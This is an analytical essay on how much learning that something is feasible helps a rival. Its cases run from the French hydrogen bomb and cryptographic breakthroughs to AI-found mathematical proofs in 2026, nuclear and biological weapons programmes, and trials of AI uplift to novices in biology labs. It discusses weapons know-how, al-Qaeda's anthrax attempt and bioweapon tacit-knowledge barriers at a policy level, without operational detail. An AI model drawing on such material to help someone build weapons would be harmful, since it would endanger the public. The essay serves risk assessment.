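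The match gave the French confidence in Carayol's design and also helped persuade them to trust Cook. A hoaxer could have described many false designs, and was unlikely to hit by chance on the one that Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, had worked out five months earlier. Billaud writes that without Carayol's note his colleagues would have struggled to understand Cook's message and might have suspected a trick.

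Billaud estimates that the tip saved one or two months. Carayol's design was already on the schedule, and Billaud thinks the first calculations would have shown that the other two were inefficient. His colleagues would probably have begun with smaller tests of the principle and fired the large devices soon afterwards. His estimate may be too low, because it assumes that everyone would have behaved sensibly once the work began, and they had not done so since April. The tip also ended the threats and dismissals from above, which Billaud blames for the silence at the September meeting.

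### How quickly each answer changed the work

| Case | What the news confirmed | First known change | Time to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm Hall | A uranium bomb had worked, and roughly what it took | A corrected theory after eight days | None planned |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | A far more powerful bomb was possible, and perhaps that it used compression | The right design idea after about 17 months | 3 years |
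| French hydrogen bomb | Which existing design was right | A new test programme after two days | 11 months |

Heisenberg and the French both moved within days, and already had nearly everything they needed. Heisenberg had to correct one calculation, and the French had to choose from a short list. A bare yes was much less useful to the Soviet scientists, because they still had to find a missing idea, or at least one whose importance they hadn't seen. On the five-level scale, Heisenberg and the Soviets received a level 3 answer and the French a level 4 one, but the state of the recipient's own work seems to have mattered as much as the level.

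The French case also shows that an answer can change a programme completely and still save little time, if it arrives just before the scientists would have found it themselves. In the spring of 1967, the same few sentences could have saved the five months during which Carayol's note lay unused. A year before that, they might have meant nothing to anyone at Limeil. Cook could not have known which of these situations he was in. A government judging the harm from a leaked answer would have the same difficulty, because the harm depends on what the rival already has in its files.

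## From existence proof to working method in mathematics, biology and AI

The French already had the right design in their files when the British hint arrived. Often nobody has a design, and then the value of a yes depends on how hard it is to get from knowing that something exists to knowing how to produce it. In mathematics that step can take longer than the age of the universe, even when everyone is certain that the thing exists, whereas in September 2026 OpenAI completed it in four days.

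### Collisions that nobody can find

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. An attacker who finds a collision between a harmless file and a harmful one can get someone to sign the first and then swap in the second. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2^256 possible fingerprints. There are more possible files than that, so some must share a fingerprint, just as two people in a group of 367 must share a birthday.

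This proof doesn't help an attacker, because it gives no clue to which files collide. The obvious way to find a colliding pair is to hash random files until two match, which takes about 2^128 attempts. At a billion trillion attempts a second, that would take about eleven billion years.

If an oracle confirmed that SHA-256 has collisions, rivals would learn nothing, because they were already certain of it. But a yes to "Could someone with $100 million find a collision within a year?" would be alarming. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway pointed out in 2006 that "a fast program for finding a collision exists" is also trivially true, because some short program just prints two colliding files, though nobody knows which program it is. People's ignorance of that program protects the hash function, so a useful question has to ask what people could do with stated resources (level 2 on the earlier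 scale).

The older function SHA-1 shows how long this can take. Collisions were certain to exist when it became an American standard in 1995. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues described an attack needing far fewer attempts than random search, though still too many for them to carry out. Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced the first actual collision in 2017. Attackers learned from the 2005 result that the search was worth pursuing, but everyone else also had twelve years' warning to stop using SHA-1.

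### A search through every program

For some problems, the existence of a fast method is enough to give you one. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a procedure that works for any problem where a computer can check a proposed answer, such as finding the factors of a number.

Levin's procedure runs every possible program but gives shorter ones more time. In round k, it runs each program of length L, up to k bits, for 2^(k−L) steps and checks anything the program prints. The encoding ensures that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the round's total below 2^k steps. If some program of length L can find and check the answer in t steps, it gets enough time by round L + log2(t), rounded up. By the end of that round, the whole search has used fewer than 4 × 2^L × t steps.

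Levin's procedure works without any knowledge of the fast program, but the factor 2^L makes it useless in practice. It slows a 100-bit program, which is about as long as a twelve-letter word, by a factor of about 10^30. Even if that program needed only one step, a computer running 10^18 steps a second would take some 40,000 years to reach it. The procedure is also no faster than random search at finding a SHA-256 collision. The two colliding files need at most 257 bits each, so the program that prints them is a little over 514 bits long, and 2^514 is far more than the 2^128 attempts that random search needs.

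The factor 2^L reflects how little information the procedure has about which program to try. A searcher with better judgement is slowed less. If a mathematician or an AI model would propose the right method once in a thousand attempts, and a computer can check each attempt, the slowdown is roughly a thousandfold. A bare yes is therefore much more useful to someone who has a good source of guesses and a reliable way to test them.

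An oracle that answers only questions about existence could also give away a complete solution. Someone who wants a SHA-256 collision can ask whether two different 257-bit files exist that have the same hash, with the first file starting with 0. They can then ask about the second bit given the first, and so on through both files. After 514 truthful answers they have both files. No single answer reveals how to find a collision, and they never have to search for one.

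### Shannon waited 45 years, Ellis less than four

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that messages can be sent over a noisy line with almost no errors. Every such line has a capacity, and at any rate below it there are codes that make the chance of error as small as you like. If noise flips 11% of the bits on a line, its capacity is about one half, so roughly two transmitted bits can reliably carry one bit of message.

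Shannon averaged the error over codes chosen at random. The average was tiny, so at least one code had to be good, and almost any random code would do. But random codes were hard to decode. With a block of 1,000 transmitted bits at half rate, the receiver would have to compare what arrived with 2^500 possible messages.

Practical codes near the Shannon limit came only in 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes. Robert Gallager had devised another family in the early 1960s that could also come close, but engineers largely ignored it until the 1990s because it demanded too much of the computers of its day. So for roughly thirty of the 45 years between Shannon's theorem and turbo codes, the idea was available but the hardware or the interest was missing. The theorem still helped throughout, because engineers had a number to aim at and could see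 how much room for improvement was left.

The gap was much shorter at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In January 1970 James Ellis showed there that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, which most cryptographers had assumed was impossible. His proof used three enormous look-up tables, which anyone could read:

1. The receiver picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and publishes the result.
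2. The sender looks up the message and the published number in the second table, and sends what it gives.
3. The receiver looks that up in the third table together with the secret number, and gets the message back.

If the first two tables are jumbled enough, an eavesdropper can only search through them. But with 100-bit secret numbers, the first table alone would have about 10^30 entries. Ellis had proved that the system could exist, but he still needed a calculation to replace the tables.

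Ellis and his colleagues failed to find a suitable calculation. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had joined GCHQ that autumn, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. The receiver would choose two large prime numbers and publish only their product, which is easy to calculate but hard to factor. Cocks had studied number theory, so much of the delay came from waiting for someone with the right training. Ellis's work was also more useful to him than a bare yes, because it described what the missing calculation had to do.

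The same thing happened faster outside GCHQ, which kept this work secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of such a system in November 1976, without an example. By April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had found essentially the same method as Cocks.

### AlphaFold and o1

Companies now sometimes demonstrate a capability while holding back most of the method. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a protein-structure prediction contest, by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest's conference but published the full method and code only in July 2021. By then David Baker's group at the University of Washington had already posted RoseTTAFold, whose accuracy came close to AlphaFold's.

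Baker's group wrote that they had explored designs using ideas related to DeepMind's, and that the contest had raised the question of whether anyone outside a leading AI company could do as well. So they took from the demonstration both a target and a rough idea of how to reach it. They also brought their own experience, having come second in the same contest and spent decades writing software for predicting protein structures. Their training data was public, and they could test predictions on a computer, so they didn't need the practical skill that reproducing a laboratory technique can require.

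OpenAI revealed less about o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. When the company previewed o1 in September 2024, it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It also published graphs showing that scores rose with more training and more thinking time. It hid the model's reasoning, apart from a few samples. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and explained how it had trained the model.

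In its paper, DeepSeek credited o1 with introducing the idea of improving answers through longer reasoning, and said that other researchers' attempts had not matched it. DeepSeek tried two popular approaches, grading each step of the reasoning and searching a tree of possible steps, and gave up on both. Simply rewarding correct final answers worked better, and in an early version it raised the score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI's graphs could not have shown DeepSeek which method to choose, but they were a good reason to keep looking after the first two failed.

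DeepSeek had other advantages, including a strong base model and a reinforcement learning algorithm it had published seven months before o1 appeared. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had found some of o1's core ideas independently. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have given DeepSeek much more than a belief that such a model was possible. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, released a similar model within days of R1, so either o1 prompted both companies' work or both had already started.

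### A rumour about the Millennium problems

The clearest recent case of feasibility news starting a search involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, so that some point in the fluid starts to move infinitely fast. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's AI proved that a breakdown can happen.

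*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how the work began. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had a new internal model that was much better than the last one, so they set it to work on all the problems still open and a few others. The agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explaining the decision: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

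Axios reports that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that OpenAI put the cost of the solution in the millions of dollars. Willison calculates that the tokens (pieces of text) the agents produced on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 43% of them, or $6.5 million. OpenAI spent the money after hearing a rumour that contained no mathematics and, by the company's account, didn't make clear which problems had been solved.

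The rumour seems to have been partly wrong. It concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI. According to Quanta Magazine, they had solved several closely related problems. A false report that somebody has done something can therefore still lead a rival to do it, as long as it is possible.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI had heard about the pair's work before it began its own. Buckmaster complains that OpenAI may have received more than news. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for much of a year. Scientific American (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, flatly denied that the company had prompted its models with the pair's proofs. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from their sessions helped to improve its models,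 but concedes that it can't rule this out. Altman said the two approaches looked different, and Quanta notes that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. The new model complicates matters further, because OpenAI might soon have tried it on these problems anyway.

| First news that it could be done | Working method | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's theorem, 1948 | Turbo codes, 1993 | 45 years |
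| Ellis's proof, January 1970 | Cocks's method, November 1973 | 3 years 10 months |
| Diffie and Hellman's proposal, November 1976 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's method, April 1977 | 5 months |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | 6 to 7 months |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Rumour about Millennium problems, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 5 September 2026 | 4 days |

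The gaps do get shorter, but the table includes only cases in which somebody succeeded. It leaves out people who heard about AlphaFold and failed to reproduce it. The recent followers also started much closer to the goal than Shannon's readers did. In September 2026, OpenAI had something close to what Levin's procedure lacks: a model that made good guesses and a computer that could check the resulting proof.

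Software security has the same two ingredients. Willison cites the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's remark that a rumour of a bug is now enough to find it, because anyone can set agents to look for it. The undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026 raise the same concern.

### Two refutations on one day

A quick follow-up is not always a response to the news, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows.

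The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which you set n switches to true or false to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition specifies a setting for each of three switches and holds if at least one of them matches. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis said that they all need at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on two computer scientists' blog, explains that OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

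OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted one of its own within a day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, and describes OpenAI's work as independent. By this account, Anthropic neither copied the proof nor began its search because of the announcement, though the publication dates alone might suggest either. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), gives OpenAI's own account, in which its model also found the disproof on 16 October and had it formalised in Lean the next day.

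If those dates are right, the announcement can't have caused Anthropic's discovery, which came ten days earlier. The dates don't rule out a rumour, though it would have had to travel within hours. Neither company says when or why it began looking, and a rumour had passed between the same two companies only weeks before. Both models also found their answer even though most experts believed the hypothesis and so expected there was nothing to find.

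A common cause is more likely, since the two companies had models of similar ability, trained on much the same published research, and were aiming them at the same famous problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 major open problems, so every competitor could see that this kind of search worked. The shared date is also less remarkable than it sounds, because if two companies each solved the same 60 problems at random times over 60 days, we should expect one pair of solutions to fall on the same day, and people would talk about that pair. In November both companies also proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

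A smaller case has a better-documented common cause. Two groups used the same AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to solve the same problem in quantum encryption and submitted their papers three hours apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. One was a graduate student who directed the model in two-hour stretches, the other a pair of professors who ran it through a system built at UCLA. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* adds that neither group knew of the other, but both had heard the problem raised at the same talk earlier that month. The talk prompted both efforts by raising the question, without saying it could be solved.

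These coincidences weaken the evidence from RoseTTAFold and R1, whose makers might have succeeded almost as soon without AlphaFold and o1. To attribute a follower's success to the news, we would want to know when the follower began and what it was doing before the news. We have that record for the Navier–Stokes case but mostly lack it for the others.

The refutation also shows that a complete, published method can be useless. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's best version tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version will ever beat the techniques practical solvers already use. So a yes to "Is there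 a method faster than 2^(cn)?" would have been true but useless to anyone hoping to break something. Anyone who heard it would also have learned little about other hard problems. Fortnow notes that the algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT makes it too large.

Within two days of the proof's publication, two computer scientists posted simpler versions. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation a month after the announcements. These researchers had a full proof to work from, so their speed is weak evidence of what a bare yes can do. OpenAI's physics result, announced on the same day, could be a better test. 张 reports that OpenAI said it had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is half of another Millennium problem, but at first withheld the AI-written proof on the advice of outside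 experts. Any competitor that produced its own proof in the meantime would have known only that one existed.

Knowing that a problem can be solved is less necessary when searches are cheap. Anthropic's model used 14 million output tokens to find its algorithm, which would cost about $700 at the price Willison used for OpenAI's model. The figure may leave out failed runs, and OpenAI's models solved fewer than one in ten of the problems they tried before the October release. Still, if a company can attempt each famous problem for a few thousand dollars, it can try them all and doesn't need an oracle to tell it which are solvable. An oracle's yes is more useful when each attempt costs millions.

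Faster searching also makes failure informative sooner. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch discusses OpenAI's October method for multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes about n^2.25 steps. He had expected to start thinking it was the best possible if nobody improved on it for "a long time", perhaps 23 or 35 days. The earlier search model gives a similar figure. A rival that began at 50% gave up after eleven years of failure, but would give up after forty days if its search ran a hundred times faster and cost a hundred times more per year. OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 was optimal, so Gasarch didn't have to wait.

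### Does it help to be told that a solution exists?

An experiment could isolate the effect of the news by giving the same hard problem to two similar groups, telling only one that somebody has solved it, and comparing how many in each group succeed. Nobody seems to have published quite this test on research problems, for people or for AI models.

The best-known experiments on people tested a more specific hint. In the early 1980s the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students found this unaided, compared with about 30% of those who had first read a story about an army that splits up and converges on a fortress. When the experimenters added that the story might help, the figure rose to about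 75%. The students already had the idea and learned from the hint that it was relevant, much as the French did from Cook's message. Because the hint confirmed a method, these results don't show how much a bare yes would help.

The evidence for AI models is anecdotal. Scientific American describes one group that told a model not to dismiss a problem just because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. Many mathematicians have found that models cite people's failed attempts as a reason not to look for new proofs. If so, a yes might help a model mainly by removing that reason to stop. But the group changed several things at once, including having many AIs work together, so nobody can say how much the encouragement contributed.

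Models are also poor judges of their own progress, which makes an outside "yes" more useful to them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave models a random sample of mathematical conjectures in several passes. Neither the length of an unsuccessful attempt nor the number of claims it proved along the way predicted success in the next pass. The model's own scores for how viable a conjecture looked averaged 0.34 for those it proved and 0.26 for those it left unresolved, a real but small difference. Some of the conjectures already had published proofs. Even when a model noted this at the start, it didn't always simply reproduce the proof, so knowing that a solution exists can sometimes lead to a different one.

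Two other papers have parts of the right design. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) includes a prompt saying that a problem is very likely unsolvable, the opposite of a yes. But its unsolvable problems have contradictory or missing information, so they don't test whether a model will keep up a long search. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one conjecture and got a correct disproof in seven runs. Such a test needs this kind of repetition, but a hint could hardly improve on that success rate.

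A harder problem would work better. If a model solved it in 20% of runs without a hint and 40% with one, researchers would need about 80 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They should also include a group in which the model is falsely told that an unsolvable problem has a solution, to see how much longer it keeps searching.

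## When knowing that a thing is possible is not enough

A mathematician who finds a proof has finished the job, but someone who knows a weapon is possible still has to build it, and has to want it enough to pay for it and accept the consequences. It has been publicly known since August 1945 that an atomic bomb works, yet only nine countries have one today.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

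In March 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, as the National Security Archive recounts. By the end of that decade, five countries had declared arsenals, India had tested a device and Israel probably had weapons. Pakistan and North Korea came later, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. About thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons, so some twenty of them gave up or failed, and more than 150 others never seriously tried.

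In the search model, even a rival that is certain of feasibility stays out if the search costs too much. With the earlier figures for the success rate, the value of success and the yearly cost, a year's work is worth ten times its cost. A rival that has heard a trustworthy yes would therefore stay out only if one of these figures changed tenfold, or all three changed by slightly more than a factor of two. Scarce materials lower the success rate, treaties and sanctions raise the cost, and an ally's protection lowers the value of success.

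Fissile material is the hardest thing to get for a nuclear weapon. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists enriched uranium or plutonium first among the things a country needs, then processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can run a large construction project. In the 1960s, staff at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that a small country's plutonium plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, or very roughly $600 million and $100 million in today's money.

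Those costs, and the difficulty of hiding the plants, keep terrorist groups from building nuclear weapons. They don't explain why Japan, Germany and Sweden have none. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in 2004 that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to build them. If that was right, about thirty of those countries had chosen not to.

Alliances explain part of that choice. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and dropped it under American pressure, because it needed American protection more than it needed a bomb. Neutral Sweden gave up its own programme in the 1960s after two decades of work, partly because of the cost and partly because its leaders doubted a bomb would make the country safer.

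The Non-Proliferation Treaty's share of the credit is harder to judge. It came into force in 1970, and the countries that had already decided against a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. Iraq signed and ran a secret programme anyway. But the treaty's inspectors make it harder to produce plutonium or enriched uranium unnoticed, which is the slowest step in most programmes. Nobody can divide the credit exactly, but the difficulty of getting material and the cost probably explain why no terrorist group has a bomb, and alliances and lack of motive explain most of the restraint among rich countries.

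This is good evidence that a yes doesn't lead everyone to build. It is weaker evidence about how people would respond to the next one, because the restraint took decades to organise. By the time the treaty came into force, five countries had tested bombs. If an oracle confirmed that some new weapon was possible, no treaty or inspectors would yet cover it, and one determined rival might be enough to do the harm.

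### Skill that nobody has written down

A rival with money and motive may still lack skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down in words or symbols and pass on, from tacit knowledge. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people can't pass it on by entirely impersonal means, according to a definition quoted in *Physics Today*. People mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it.

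MacKenzie and Spinardi use the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building a bomb. If all design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. Everyone would still know that a bomb was possible, but anyone who wanted to make one would have to partly reinvent it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, therefore lists the loss of this knowledge as one thing that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

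The United States once came close to testing, by accident, whether knowing that a thing can be made is enough to make it. In the 1980s it made a classified warhead material called Fogbank, and some years after production ended it needed more. The engineers knew that the material could be made because their predecessors had made it. But the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had left. The new material had defects until engineers worked out that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised.

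Later bomb programmes also took longer than the first. The Manhattan Project took about three years. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, took five years and nine months from its decision in January 1947, and China took nearly ten years. But both had far less money and industry than wartime America, so skill can explain only part of the difference.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes a similar argument about living organisms, which are sensitive to small changes in handling. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes how a Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until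 a team of designers came to work alongside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. They had far more help than an oracle's bare "yes" would provide, and it came from colleagues who wanted them to succeed.

Some of this knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up. Secret programmes have particular trouble building it because they keep their people apart to avoid detection. According to *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), the same obstacles held back Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists. The cult tried for several years to make biological weapons, and in 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain. None of the cult's biological attacks is known to have killed anyone. Its chemists did make sarin, a nerve gas, which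 killed thirteen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Aum's leaders knew that biological weapons were feasible, since several governments had built them, but this helped them little. A lack of tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain their failure, because using a harmless strain was at least partly a mistake in selection, which a better-informed adviser might have caught.

Other biologists think this barrier is lower than it looks. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They say critics often fail to distinguish these two kinds of skill, and that some expert judgement may be unnecessary for a dangerous result. Revill and Jefferson argue that better communications technology has already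 eroded parts of the barrier.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments create false security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. The case is worrying, but it is weak evidence about biology, because Aum also succeeded at chemistry.

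### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore tested the question of skill directly by asking two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them the next year, and Pipkorn later left. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next.

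The managers wanted the physicists to get no help from the experts around them, so they let the team communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. A conversation might give something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". A raised eyebrow carries about as much information as an oracle's yes, and weapons designers thought it could spoil a three-year experiment. They worried about level 4 answers, which would tell the team whether a particular approach worked.

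The physicists finished in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work. They didn't learn that their design was credible until after their last briefing at the laboratory, when James Frank, a veteran designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson recalled that the explosion would have been of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. The team thought it could rely on the design without a test, but saw no way to do the same for a hydrogen bomb, which fits the trouble France was then having in developing one.

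The result counts against the strongest form of the argument from tacit knowledge, since nobody on the team had designed a bomb or trained under someone who had. But they had Livermore's computers, and they produced only a paper design, so they never had to make plutonium or machine a part. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Even after watching them succeed, he thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints.

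Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden compared themselves with the wartime team at Los Alamos, which was larger and more experienced. Their own advantages, they wrote, were a large published literature and "knowing that a bomb could be built". Nobody can tell how much each advantage helped, because there was no comparison team that had the literature but doubted that a bomb would work.

### How al-Qaeda came to notice biological weapons

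In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote a memo to the group's military commander about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when its enemies "drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001. It is unusually clear evidence that talk about a weapon prompted somebody to look for it.

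These enemies had drawn attention to an already known scientific fact, which makes this an example of Bostrom's attention hazard. They had also claimed that the weapons were easy to make. In the search model, such a claim raises the rival's estimate of the success rate.

Al-Qaeda's leaders initially set aside $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri recognized that skill was an obstacle and thought that finding a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest way forward. The group approached a Pakistani government scientist, who attended conferences in Europe and looked for a suitable anthrax strain, but the arrangement broke down. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American degree in biology, then spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion that autumn ended the work, and investigators found no sign that he had produced a weapon.

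The warnings led to a real but small and unsuccessful programme. Its failure doesn't show that al-Qaeda could never have succeeded, because the war stopped the search after two and a half years. In the earlier model, the rival that started with a 30% belief would have kept trying for 6.75 years.

### Red mercury and the hafnium bomb

Rivals also chase things that don't exist. From the 1980s, dealers offered "red mercury", supposedly a Soviet substance that made nuclear bombs small and easy to build. No laboratory has confirmed a sample with that property, but Samuel Cohen, the physicist who invented the neutron bomb, believed in it. In 2015, C. J. Chivers reported in *The New York Times Magazine* that the Islamic State had been trying to buy some.

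Governments can make the same mistake. In the late 1990s Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported that X-rays from a dental machine had made a form of hafnium release its stored energy early. One gram of this hafnium stores about as much energy as 300 kg of TNT, so a real effect would have been valuable. In 2001 a team from three American national laboratories looked for the effect with a far more intense X-ray source and found nothing. The Pentagon's research agency still later spent millions of dollars on the idea.

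An unreliable oracle can still help its owner's rivals, even though they waste money on its mistakes. Suppose it answers yes for 80% of feasible weapons and 20% of impossible ones. A rival that initially put the chance of feasibility at 5% would raise it to 17% after hearing a yes, start searching, and give up if it had not succeeded after 3.2 years. About five times in six, the weapon is impossible and the rival wastes 6.4 units. But the rare successes are worth enough to cover those losses, so on average the rival gains slightly from listening.

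A rival loses on average only if it overrates the source. If it trusted the oracle completely, it would keep paying for an impossible weapon indefinitely. Buyers of red mercury were in a somewhat similar position, since they blamed each fake on the dealer and kept looking for the real thing.

### Which of these barriers AI lowers

AI has helped most with the parts of the work done at a desk. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology tests done entirely on computers, but they did worse than the models alone. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing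 a workable laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet.

The largest hands-on laboratory trial gave a much less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. Everyone worked without instruction in a laboratory that the researchers had already equipped and stocked.

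Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, though even this difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

| Task for non-experts | Odds of success with AI, relative to internet only |
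|---|---|
| Writing a laboratory procedure (UK AI Security Institute) | 4.7 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 1.8 |
| Completing all the core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.8 |

The last figure is very uncertain because so few people finished. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% to succeed without AI and 27% with it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, calls this a positive trend.

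Wrong choices of DNA or method held back many participants in one task of the trial, although many readers took the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the notebooks and AI conversations from that task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, but 31 of those used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, often after bad advice from the AI. The other 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

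More people therefore failed at choosing what to do than at carrying it out. If all 60 had chosen well and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues add that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies can complete hard laboratory tasks with AI, but it gives no success rate for people working without AI.

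These trials studied novices, whereas a government or a large company can hire experts. There seem to be no published controlled trials of whether AI helps experienced biologists at the bench. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. OpenAI points out that one reason is that people can check a mathematical idea without an experiment, while most advances in biology depend on repeated laboratory work.

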